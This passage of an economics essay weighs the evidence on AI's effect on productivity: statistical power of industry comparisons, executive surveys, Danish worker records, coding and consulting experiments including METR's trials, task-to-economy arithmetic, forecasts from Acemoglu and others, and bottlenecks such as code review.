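The comparison has an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, at the usual 5 percent level, only if the true difference is at least about three times the standard error. Productivity growth in the industries that use more AI would therefore have to rise by about 2.1 percentage points a year more than in the others. If AI adds nothing in the industries that use it less, a difference that large means AI is adding just over 1 point a year to national productivity growth, which is more than the whole 0.7-point pickup in US productivity growth since the 2010s.

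| AI's contribution to national growth (points a year) | Difference between heavy and light users | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 0.7 (the whole pickup) | 1.4 | 46% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 76% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 98% |

So even if AI had caused the whole pickup, this test would miss it more often than not. If the effect were 0.25 to 0.5 points, The Economist's estimate for 2025, the test would miss it at least three times in four.

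Halving the assumed noise would halve the effect needed, but 3 points seems reasonable because Highfill and Samuels also have a standard error of 0.7 points on their labour productivity estimate, with more industries and a much shorter recent period.

Some of the other assumptions favor detection. If light users gained half as much as heavy users, the chance of detecting a 0.7-point national contribution would fall from 46 to about 10 percent. Syverson's later period starts in 2019, but generative AI was hardly used before 2023. An effect of 0.7 points a year that began in 2023 would average only 0.35 points over the six years, and the chance of detecting it would be about 15 percent.

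Luck's claim is therefore right for very large effects but too strong for moderate ones. If AI had already been adding 1.5 percentage points a year to national growth, mostly through the industries that use it most, a comparison like this would almost certainly have detected it. We can learn much less from his results about whether AI added a few tenths of a point.

### Reorganization in the heaviest adopters

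The productivity J-curve could also hide AI's effect in these comparisons, because the firms that use AI most are probably spending the most time reorganizing around it. Suppose AI allows a consulting firm's staff to do 2 percent more work per hour, but the firm moves about 2 percent of its hours from client projects to redesigning how it operates. Its measured productivity stays the same. If the productivity of a restaurant chain that doesn't use AI also stays the same, comparing the two would show no effect from AI. If the consulting firm moved 4 percent of its hours instead, AI would appear to lower productivity.

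In *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, her slides on the research by Bick and his colleagues, the Harvard Business School economist Raffaella Sadun expects a steeper productivity dip for generative AI than the standard J-curve implies. She argues that firms have to experiment because they can't tell in advance which tasks AI will help with, and that experienced staff may resist changes that devalue their expertise. She expects longer delays and then sharper transitions.

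That could help explain Luck's results, but it fits poorly with the studies that find industries that use AI heavily are already growing faster. If a large dip were also holding down those industries' measured growth, the true link between AI use and growth would be even larger than the estimates, which already look too big.

### What older industry data can show about AI agents

AI agents carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing a whole program, largely on their own. An industry that gained little from a chatbot in 2024 could gain far more from agents, and the ranking of industries by exposure to AI may also change.

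*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) offers evidence of such a change. It examines firms' job postings after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a version of Anthropic's coding agent. Three older measures of AI exposure, or how much a firm's jobs overlap with AI's abilities, did not significantly predict how its postings changed after controlling for industry and firm characteristics. Measures designed for agents did significantly predict the changes six and nine months after the release. Job postings don't measure productivity, but the result suggests that exposure measures built for earlier AI may misclassify industries in 2026.

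The growth data in these studies all end before 2026. The BEA published its detailed accounts for 2024 in April 2026, and if it keeps to that schedule, it will publish those for 2026 in spring 2028.

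## What firms report and what workers' records show

Surveys that ask firms what AI has changed produce results within months, while detailed industry accounts take more than a year. Most executives say that AI has had no effect on their firm's productivity so far, and official records of Danish workers show no effect on pay or hours. A study of European firms found a much larger productivity gain among those that adopted AI. Each result has a different weakness, and only the European study compares productivity between firms that use AI and firms that don't.

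### How many firms and workers use AI

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers to extra questions about AI that the US Census Bureau added to its fortnightly business survey. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. The firms using AI employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms were more likely to use it.

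Fifty-seven percent of the firms that used AI used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT, and very few used it in production or distribution. Two thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace any tasks. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number.

Other surveys give much higher rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with two others from November 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI at work. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to senior executives, firms that used some kind of AI employed 78 percent of workers.

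Allen thinks the biggest reason for the difference is that some surveys count firms and others count people. Ninety-five percent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only 27 percent of workers. Suppose a town has nine cafés, each with four staff and no AI, and a bank with 164 staff, half of whom use AI. Ten percent of the town's firms use AI, but 82 percent of its workers have an employer that uses it, and 41 percent use it themselves.

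Weighting by employment explains less of the gap than Allen suggests. It raises the Census rate from 18 to 32 percent, less than a quarter of the way to 78. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions and from who answers them. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of technologies to tick, including robotics and machine learning, while the Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know. Executives may also feel pressure to say their firm uses AI.

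The Census figures are probably too low. Firms employing 41 percent of workers told the bureau that their workers used AI for work tasks, and 41 percent of workers said in the population survey that they used generative AI at work. Both numbers could be right only if every employee of those firms used AI and almost nobody else did. So either many firms don't know that their staff use AI, or workers exaggerate how much they use it.

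Payment records seem to show wider adoption. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, which handles business payments. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) points out that the data cover only firms in Ramp's transaction sample. Those firms may differ a lot from the average US business.

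| Source | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Bonney and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Workers whose employer uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Nov 2025 | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Ramp | Sept 2026 | Firms in its sample that paid for AI | 56% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Nov 2025 | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

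AI use has risen since then. The share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent until early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October it had reached 24.6 percent, according to a chart of the bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Firms' plans in spring had implied about 22 percent by autumn. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the October share was 40.7 percent, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

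These rates aren't comparable with those from before November 2025, when the bureau broadened its question. That change raised measured adoption from about 10 to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

Allen reports that only 12 percent of workers used generative AI every day in the week before the November survey, so large effects on a typical firm's total output would be surprising.

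### What executives say AI has done

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The researchers recruited them with central banks in three of the countries. In the US and UK surveys, staff checked respondents' identities and didn't pay them. This makes the answers more trustworthy than those from most online surveys.

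Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of executives said it had not affected their sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected employment. The researchers turned the answers into numbers by counting a small effect as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent. On that basis, AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29 percent over three years, or about 0.1 percent a year.

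The true figure could be somewhat higher because executives might describe a very small gain as no effect. If AI had raised productivity by 0.5 percent at each firm that reported no effect, the average gain would still be only about 0.7 percent over three years, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

Executives expect more from the next three years, with an average gain of 1.4 percent across the four countries and 2.3 percent in the United States, though 60 percent of executives expect no effect. In the United Kingdom, where the researchers had asked the same questions in early 2025, the expected three-year gain rose from 1.5 percent then to 1.9 percent by the end of the year.

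Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 US executives at almost the same time, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs). They measured AI's effect in two ways. First, they asked how much AI had changed labour productivity, which they defined as output per worker. The average answer for 2025 was 1.8 percent. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated

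implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If a firm thinks AI raised its revenue by 1 percent and lowered its employment by 0.5 percent, the implied productivity gain is 1.5 percent. The average implied gain in 2025 was only 0.6 percent. It was about 0.8 percent in finance and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. At least three quarters of the firms had no implied gain.

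The researchers sometimes call the implied gain "measured" productivity, but it also comes from executives' opinions. Nobody checked it against the firms' accounts, which could not have confirmed or refuted it anyway, because they record total revenue without showing how much came from AI.

| Estimate | Past gain per year | Expected gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | 0.1% | 0.5% |
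| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, implied | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The first survey, by Yotzov and colleagues, asked about three years, while the others asked about 2025 and 2026 alone. If nearly all of AI's effect came in 2025, the first survey would imply a gain of almost 0.3 percent that year for US firms. That is half the gain implied by the second survey and about a sixth of the gain that executives reported directly.

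The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Executives give the highest number when asked about output per worker, and lower numbers when asked about sales or revenue. A finance chief who sees staff finishing reports faster may sincerely say that productivity has risen, even if the company hasn't sold any more.

Executives are fairly good at predicting their own firms' sales. In one of the panels that Yotzov and colleagues used, a firm that expected ten percentage points more growth than another went on to grow about five points more. Executives can check a sales forecast against actual sales, but they never see how the firm would have done without AI, so if revenue rises 6 percent, crediting one point of that to AI is largely guesswork.

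Adding up the firms' answers could also overstate the gain to the country. Baslandze and colleagues find that implied gains were largest at firms that had invested in AI to develop new products or reach more customers. If an insurer uses AI to win business from a rival, its revenue per employee rises and the rival's falls. The insurer's CFO credits AI with the gain, but the rival's CFO probably won't report the loss as an effect of using AI.

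### European firms that adopted AI

Economists can avoid relying on executives' opinions by comparing the productivity of firms that use AI with that of firms that don't. But Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive, larger and better-paying firms in the United Kingdom were more likely to use AI, so economists who simply compared the two groups would credit AI with advantages those firms already had.

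Aldasoro and colleagues' *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) tries to remove the effect of good managers choosing AI by using American firms to predict which European firms would adopt it. The paper matches each European firm with similar US firms, measures how many of them used AI, and tests whether European firms with more AI use among their American peers were more productive. This should work because a European firm's management doesn't determine what its American peers do. The paper estimates that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4 percent, with no loss of jobs.

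This method works only if American adoption is unrelated to European productivity except through AI. A worldwide boom in medical devices, for example, would raise the productivity of European manufacturers and give their American peers more money to spend on AI. The estimate of AI's effect would then include part of the boom's effect.

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, or more capital per worker, which also raises doubts about its size. If capital's share of costs is 0.4, raising output per hour by 4 percent in this way takes about 10 percent more capital per worker. Few firms have spent that much on AI. The firms in the study may have been buying other equipment and software at the same time, in which case the 4 percent gain came from all of that investment and not from AI alone. The largest gains were in medium and large firms, which can most easily afford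 such investment.

Baslandze and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the United States, where capital deepening accounted for only about 15 percent of the implied gains. Subscriptions don't add to a firm's capital, and the team's later column, *AI, productivity, and work*, reports that subscriptions, services and training make up 65 percent of AI spending at smaller firms and 54 percent at large ones.

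The 4 percent estimate is the best evidence here that AI can make a noticeable difference to a whole firm. But the data begin in 2019, well before ChatGPT, so they partly reflect older kinds of AI, such as systems that forecast demand or detect faults. The estimate may therefore not be a good guide to the gains from giving office workers a chatbot.

### Danish workers' pay and hours

The most detailed evidence on workers comes from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. They invited 115,000 workers to take a survey in late 2024 and received about 25,000 usable responses from 7,000 workplaces.

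They then compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for workers who used AI chatbots and for similar workers who did not. As in the comparisons between industries, looking at changes removes any advantage users already had, provided the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no average effect of chatbots on earnings, hourly wages or recorded hours, and their estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they had become much more productive. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or shed staff differently from others. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations did fall, as it has in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not cause the decline.

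American firms also report little effect on jobs. In the Census Bureau's latest figures, which Tabarrok cites, 2.3 percent of firms reported that AI increased their total employment over six months, 2.0 percent reported a decrease and 95.7 percent reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

The Danish study is strong evidence about pay and hours, but the researchers couldn't test whether output per hour had changed because their data on firms' revenue ended in 2022. Firms may also keep most of any productivity gain. If workers received a quarter of it in higher pay, an 8 percent gain would raise their pay by only 2 percent, about the largest effect the study can't rule out. Recorded hours are a poor measure of time saved, because someone who finishes a task early usually stays at work and does something else. Among chatbot users,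 85 percent said they used the time they saved for other tasks.

Some of those other tasks came from AI. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use or provided tools or training, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had more to do. Among teachers who had never used one, one in ten reported extra work, mostly monitoring students' use of AI and responding to it.

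AI seemed to help some people change jobs. Chatbot users were more likely than others to have switched occupations, often into IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. Too few of them switched to affect the average. AI may not be the cause, because people who were about to move to a better job may have been more inclined to try new tools.

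The records show that two years of widespread chatbot use barely affected pay or hours in the jobs where effects seemed most likely. They end in December 2024, before most firms had access to capable AI agents, so they don't show whether agents will have the same result.

### Why executives perceive larger gains than they can account for

Executives in the US survey thought AI had raised productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025, three times the 0.6 percent implied by their own estimates of revenue and employment. Baslandze and colleagues think the missing gains are mostly delayed, as the J-curve would suggest, because staff improve products and ways of working before sales rise. In each of the four sectors they studied, the gain executives perceived in 2025 was about the same as the gain implied by their expectations for 2026.

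This match isn't very strong evidence, because the 2026 figures were forecasts. A finance chief who is too optimistic about AI would probably overestimate both what it did last year and what it will earn next year.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a delay, using Census data on US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable at first, and gains came later. They also accumulated more unfinished goods and bought more robots, as would be expected if they were rebuilding their production lines.

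Few of the firms in the CFO survey were doing anything so ambitious. To explain the whole gap, work that had not yet produced returns would have to be worth about 1.2 percent of output in one year, close to the largest understatement of growth during the software boom. For a firm with the sample's median revenue of $46 million, that is about $550,000 of new, unrecorded assets, but the median firm spent only about $2,000 on AI in 2025. Firms that perceived large gains surely spent more, and staff time may have cost much more than the software. Even so, it is hard to believe that firms created that much in unrecorded assets while spending so little on AI.

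The new tasks in the Danish survey also suggest that delay only partly explains the weak productivity statistics. About 26 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as writing policies or customizing tools, which could raise productivity later. Another 35 percent involved checking AI's output or making sure that people used it properly, and that work may continue for as long as people use AI.

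Even when people work faster, a firm may not produce more. *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, by Imas, describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of about 100,000 software engineers at 500 firms. The study used records of the engineers' work instead of their opinions. After a firm bought AI coding tools, its engineers completed tasks 8.7 percent faster, with no measurable loss of quality. Output rose at firms that sell software, but not at firms such as banks and retailers that write software for their own use. A retailer whose website is already good enough may have no use for more code. If it doesn't reduce its staff either, the time saved will never raise its measured productivity.

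In other cases, customers may get the gain. Suppose AI lets every translation firm produce 5 percent more pages with the same staff, and competition pushes prices down by 5 percent. Revenue per worker hardly changes, so the implied measure shows almost no gain. Official statistics are adjusted for falling prices, so they would include the extra pages. Over a few years, though, this effect can't explain much of the gap unless AI has already lowered prices across many industries.

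National data offer a rough test of the delay explanation. When Baslandze and colleagues weighted their results to represent the US economy, the implied productivity gain from AI was 0.6 percent for 2025, and executives expected 1.9 percent for 2026. US labour productivity grew by 2.1 percent both in 2025 and in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If both of the executives' figures were right, productivity growth from everything except AI would have dropped from 1.5 percent to about 0.2 percent. It is much more likely that AI's contribution fell well short of what executives expected.

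Executives therefore probably overestimated how much AI would raise revenue per worker in 2026, and may have overestimated how much it had already raised output in 2025. Some of those gains could still arrive later. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 US workers, who on average expected AI to raise productivity at their firm by 0.9 percent over three years, less than half the 2.3 percent that US executives expected.

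The CFO survey could test the delay explanation more directly by asking the same questions about 2026 once the year is over. If executives then report revenue and employment changes that imply a gain near 1.8 percent, the delay explanation will be much more plausible. If the implied gain is still about 0.6 percent while they say AI has raised output per worker by 3 percent, it will be hard to keep attributing the difference to a delay.

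## Experiments on single tasks and the step from tasks to the whole economy

Executives can only guess how their firms would have done without AI. Experiments instead compare people who have an AI tool with similar people who do not. Most experiments find that AI saves time, sometimes a lot of it, but each covers a narrow set of tasks. The gain to the whole economy also depends on how much work resembles those tasks, how often people use AI for it, and what they do with the time they save.

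### Gains in customer support, coding and consulting

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company while it gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour. According to Imas, the least experienced agents improved by 30 to 35 percent, while the most skilled gained very little and sometimes did slightly worse work. The assistant seems to have passed on what the best agents had already worked out.

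Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2025) combined three randomized trials of nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers who used an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted to a project. But the success rate of their builds, or attempts to turn code into a working program, fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra activity was probably trial and error.

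AI can also make work worse when people rely on it for the wrong task. In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those using GPT-4 finished suitable tasks 25 percent faster. On tasks beyond GPT-4's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it.

The results are weaker when researchers measure what a business earns. Nicholas Otis and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave some of them an AI adviser over WhatsApp for five months. The adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who were already doing well seemed to gain about 15 percent, and those who were struggling lost 8 to 10 percent.

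### METR's trial and what has changed since

The best-known experiment in which AI slowed people down comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from their projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Over 246 tasks, allowing AI made the work take 19 percent longer.

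The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they estimated that it had done so by 20 percent, which was off by about 40 percentage points. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

The developers predicted how long a task would take reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times, but they misjudged the difference AI made. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they could easily have mistaken that for taking less time.

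Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well, where AI had little to add. Becker and his colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal.

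METR (2026) started a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

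METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on the tasks where developers had expected AI to help most. The gains on the missing tasks could have been much larger.

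METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In the pilot described in its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, and the researchers randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This 1.8-times speedup is the gain from a newer model over an older one, on one task with a clear score.

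Data from developers' ordinary work show much less benefit from the same model. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had been using it and compared them with 8,908 who used the weaker Opus 4.8. With Fable 5, the share of pull requests that became part of a project within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher, a difference that could be chance. Across several other model upgrades in 2026 that Hua studied, developers who switched completed 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who didn't (confidence interval −4.9 to +10.2 percent).

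The share of work accepted could hardly have risen, because it was already above 90 percent and nearly all the developers were approving their own. The weekly count has more room to grow, but a corrected typo adds as much to it as a major feature, so a developer who used a better model to attempt harder tasks would show no gain.

METR's slowdown is therefore weak evidence about current tools. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because the best national figures on time saved come from asking workers.

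### The arithmetic from tasks to the economy

The economy-wide gain is roughly the product of three numbers:

gain in output per hour ≈ share of work AI can help with × share of that work done with AI × extra output per hour of AI use

Suppose AI can help with half of a law firm's work, the staff use it for a fifth of that half, and they get 30 percent more done while using it. The firm's output per hour then rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3 percent, even though an experiment on drafting contracts would measure the 30 percent gain.

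In quarterly US surveys for *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask people who used generative AI at work how many more hours they would have needed without it. The estimated savings added up to 1.62 percent of all US working hours in early 2025 and 2.16 percent in early 2026. The 2026 figure equals 52 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone with a job, including those who never use AI.

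In mid-2025, workers reported using AI for 5.7 percent of their work hours and saving 1.81 percent of their hours as a result. They therefore got about 32 percent more done in each hour with AI, slightly above the 15 to 30 percent that researchers typically find in real workplaces. If the ratio of time saved to time using AI was the same in early 2026, workers were by then using AI for about 6.8 percent of their hours.

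Nobody knows how much work AI could help with. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that for more than 40 percent of job tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do them use AI. Based on this, the table uses 40 percent as a rough guess for the share of working time AI could help with. If that is right, people use AI for about 17 percent of the work it could help with. The final column spreads each gain over ten years.

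| Case | Work AI can help with | Share of that done with AI | Extra output per hour of use | Total gain | Points a year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, as workers report it | 40% | 17% | 32% | 2.2% | 0.2 |
| Half the gain per hour | 40% | 17% | 16% | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| Twice as much use | 40% | 34% | 32% | 4.4% | 0.4 |
| AI used wherever it can help | 40% | 100% | 32% | 12.8% | 1.2 |
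| The same, with twice the gain per hour | 40% | 100% | 64% | 25.6% | 2.3 |
| The same, with twice as much suitable work | 80% | 100% | 64% | 51.2% | 4.2 |

Doubling any one factor doubles the total. Use has the most room to grow, since it could rise almost sixfold without AI getting any better. But that rise would add only about 1.2 points a year for ten years, the same as earlier general-purpose technologies added. The true figure would probably be lower, because people tend to start with the tasks where AI helps most, so the average gain should fall as they use it for other tasks.

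Differences between occupations suggest what is realistic soon. Bick and colleagues found that workers in business and financial jobs reported saving 3.2 percent of their hours in early 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. If everyone saved that much, the national figure would rise by only half. Workers in personal care reported saving 0.9 percent in the spring of 2026, down from 1.6 percent the quarter before. Such a large change in three months suggests that the samples for single occupations are small.

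The formula doesn't work if AI can do a task with no human time, because there are no hours of use to multiply. If AI took over 40 percent of all work and people moved to the other 60 percent, the same workforce could produce 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67 times as much. Over ten years, that would add more than five percentage points a year to growth, which would be transformative. It would require AI that people don't need to supervise. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

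SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that the survey team used a standard model of production to estimate that saving 1.6 percent of hours had raised labour productivity by 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release. The same ratio gives a rise of about 1.7 percent by early 2026, or roughly half a point a year. That would equal most of the 0.7-point pickup in US productivity growth, although the pickup began before ChatGPT. If workers overstate their savings twofold, AI has added about a quarter of a point a year.

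### Acemoglu's estimate and later forecasts

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the same kind of arithmetic to produce a well-known low forecast. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of US work, and assumed that within ten years firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for 23 percent of that work, or 4.6 percent of the total. Based on early experiments, he assumed that AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27 percent, which would lower their total costs by roughly 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a gain of about 0.7 percent in total factor productivity (TFP).

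Acemoglu then lowered the estimate, because the early experiments covered easy tasks and later gains would have to come from harder ones. The new estimate was a total of 0.53 percent over ten years, or about 0.05 percentage points a year.

His assumption about use now looks too low. By mid-2025, people were already using generative AI for 5.7 percent of US working hours, though that doesn't mean AI did all the work in those hours. The 23 percent also came from a study of computer vision, where setting up a system for a single task could be expensive, whereas a chatbot subscription costs little and works for many tasks.

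Workers' reports imply that AI has already raised productivity by more than he expected it to by 2034. If labour makes up 60 percent of costs, saving 2.16 percent of hours raises TFP by about 1.3 percent, more than twice the 0.53 percent he forecast over ten years. Workers would have to be overstating their savings by a factor of about 2.4 for the true gain to be that low. METR's trial makes an error of that size plausible, but does not show that most workers make it.

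The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu in 2024 with two estimates. One assumed that AI would match electricity, which added 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, or information technology, which added 0.8. The other used Acemoglu's method with different inputs, taken from recent studies, and its results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. The highest was more than 20 times Acemoglu's estimate, so his method does little to narrow the range of possible effects. The comparison with electricity doesn't help much either, because it assumes that AI is as important as electricity, which is what the two sides disagree about.

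Hazan (2026), in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*, collects several other forecasts. The table converts them to ten-year totals.

| Forecast | Points a year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from past technologies | 0.8–1.3 | 8–14% |
| Bontadini and colleagues, United States | Up to 1.0 | Up to 10% |
| Bontadini and colleagues, Europe | About 0.3 | 3% |
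| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 16% |

Filippo Bontadini and colleagues also estimate that software and AI accounted for half of US labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024. This is weak evidence about generative AI. Hardly anyone used it for most of those years, so most of that contribution must have come from ordinary software.

Even the most optimistic of these forecasts, at 1.5 points a year, is only slightly above the 1.3 points that Aghion and Bunel attribute to electricity. Forecasts of much faster growth depend on AI taking over whole jobs or speeding up research and invention. Acemoglu's calculation leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, so it doesn't rule out a large effect from them.

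### Slow steps and checking

A job usually has several steps, and speeding up one of them may only create a queue at the next. Suppose a company has 15 engineers. Twelve write code and three review it, and each reviewer can keep up with four writers. If AI doubles the speed of writing, the company still finishes no more software, because the reviewers are already fully occupied. But if two of the writers become reviewers, the remaining ten writers can do the work that 20 did before, and five reviewers can keep up with them. Output then rises by 67 percent without any further improvement in AI.

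Software companies seem to have this problem. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing people who adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent, but raised the number of projects people worked on by only 50 percent and releases of finished software by only 30 percent.

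Demirer and his colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows. This measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and at 0.25 it is hard. If both inputs matter equally, a single stage of production looks like this:

finished output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, finished output is also 1. Increasing code by 180 percent, to 2.8, raises finished output by 24 percent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent, because people still have to do the rest.

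Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find the same thing in a study of software engineers that now covers 718 firms. After a firm adopted AI coding agents, its engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more code back for changes.

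Slow steps mostly delay the gains, because firms can move people to the overloaded step or redesign the process, as in the example. Demirer and his colleagues also expect better AI to relieve some bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). But a step that nothing can speed up limits the gain permanently.

AI adds a slow step of its own, which is checking its output. Hazan cites a 2026 study by the software company Workday, which found that 37 to 40 percent of the time AI appears to save goes into reviewing and correcting what it produces. If workers ignored this when answering the national survey, the true saving in early 2026 was about 1.3 percent of hours instead of 2.16. They may well subtract their own checking time, but they probably don't subtract other people's. For example, a developer can save an hour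 by submitting sloppy code that takes a reviewer two extra hours to deal with.

People need to check AI's work less once they know where they can trust it. Imas describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which radiologists supported by AI did 44 percent fewer mammogram readings than under the usual system, where two people read each scan, and found 29 percent more cancers. But it took a very large trial to establish this, and in some jobs the law will keep requiring a person to sign off however good the AI gets.

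### Low-value work, leisure and contests

AI can save a lot of time on work that wouldn't be worth doing without it. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would otherwise have taken ten, and could truthfully report saving nine hours. But if the chart is worth only as much as an hour and a half of ordinary work, nobody would have made it without AI, and the real gain is half an hour.

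METR (2026) tested for this in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Even those answers may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

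This kind of gain never existed, so it cannot appear later. It also affects the national figures, because a survey that asks how long the same work would have taken without AI counts all nine hours for the chart.

Workers can also take the time they save as leisure. They are better off, but measured productivity stays the same. The gain could still show up later if their employer notices and assigns more work, or doesn't replace people who leave. It would never show up if a slower pace became a normal part of the job. How much of the saved time workers take as leisure is uncertain, and The Economist notes that some studies find people working longer when they use AI.

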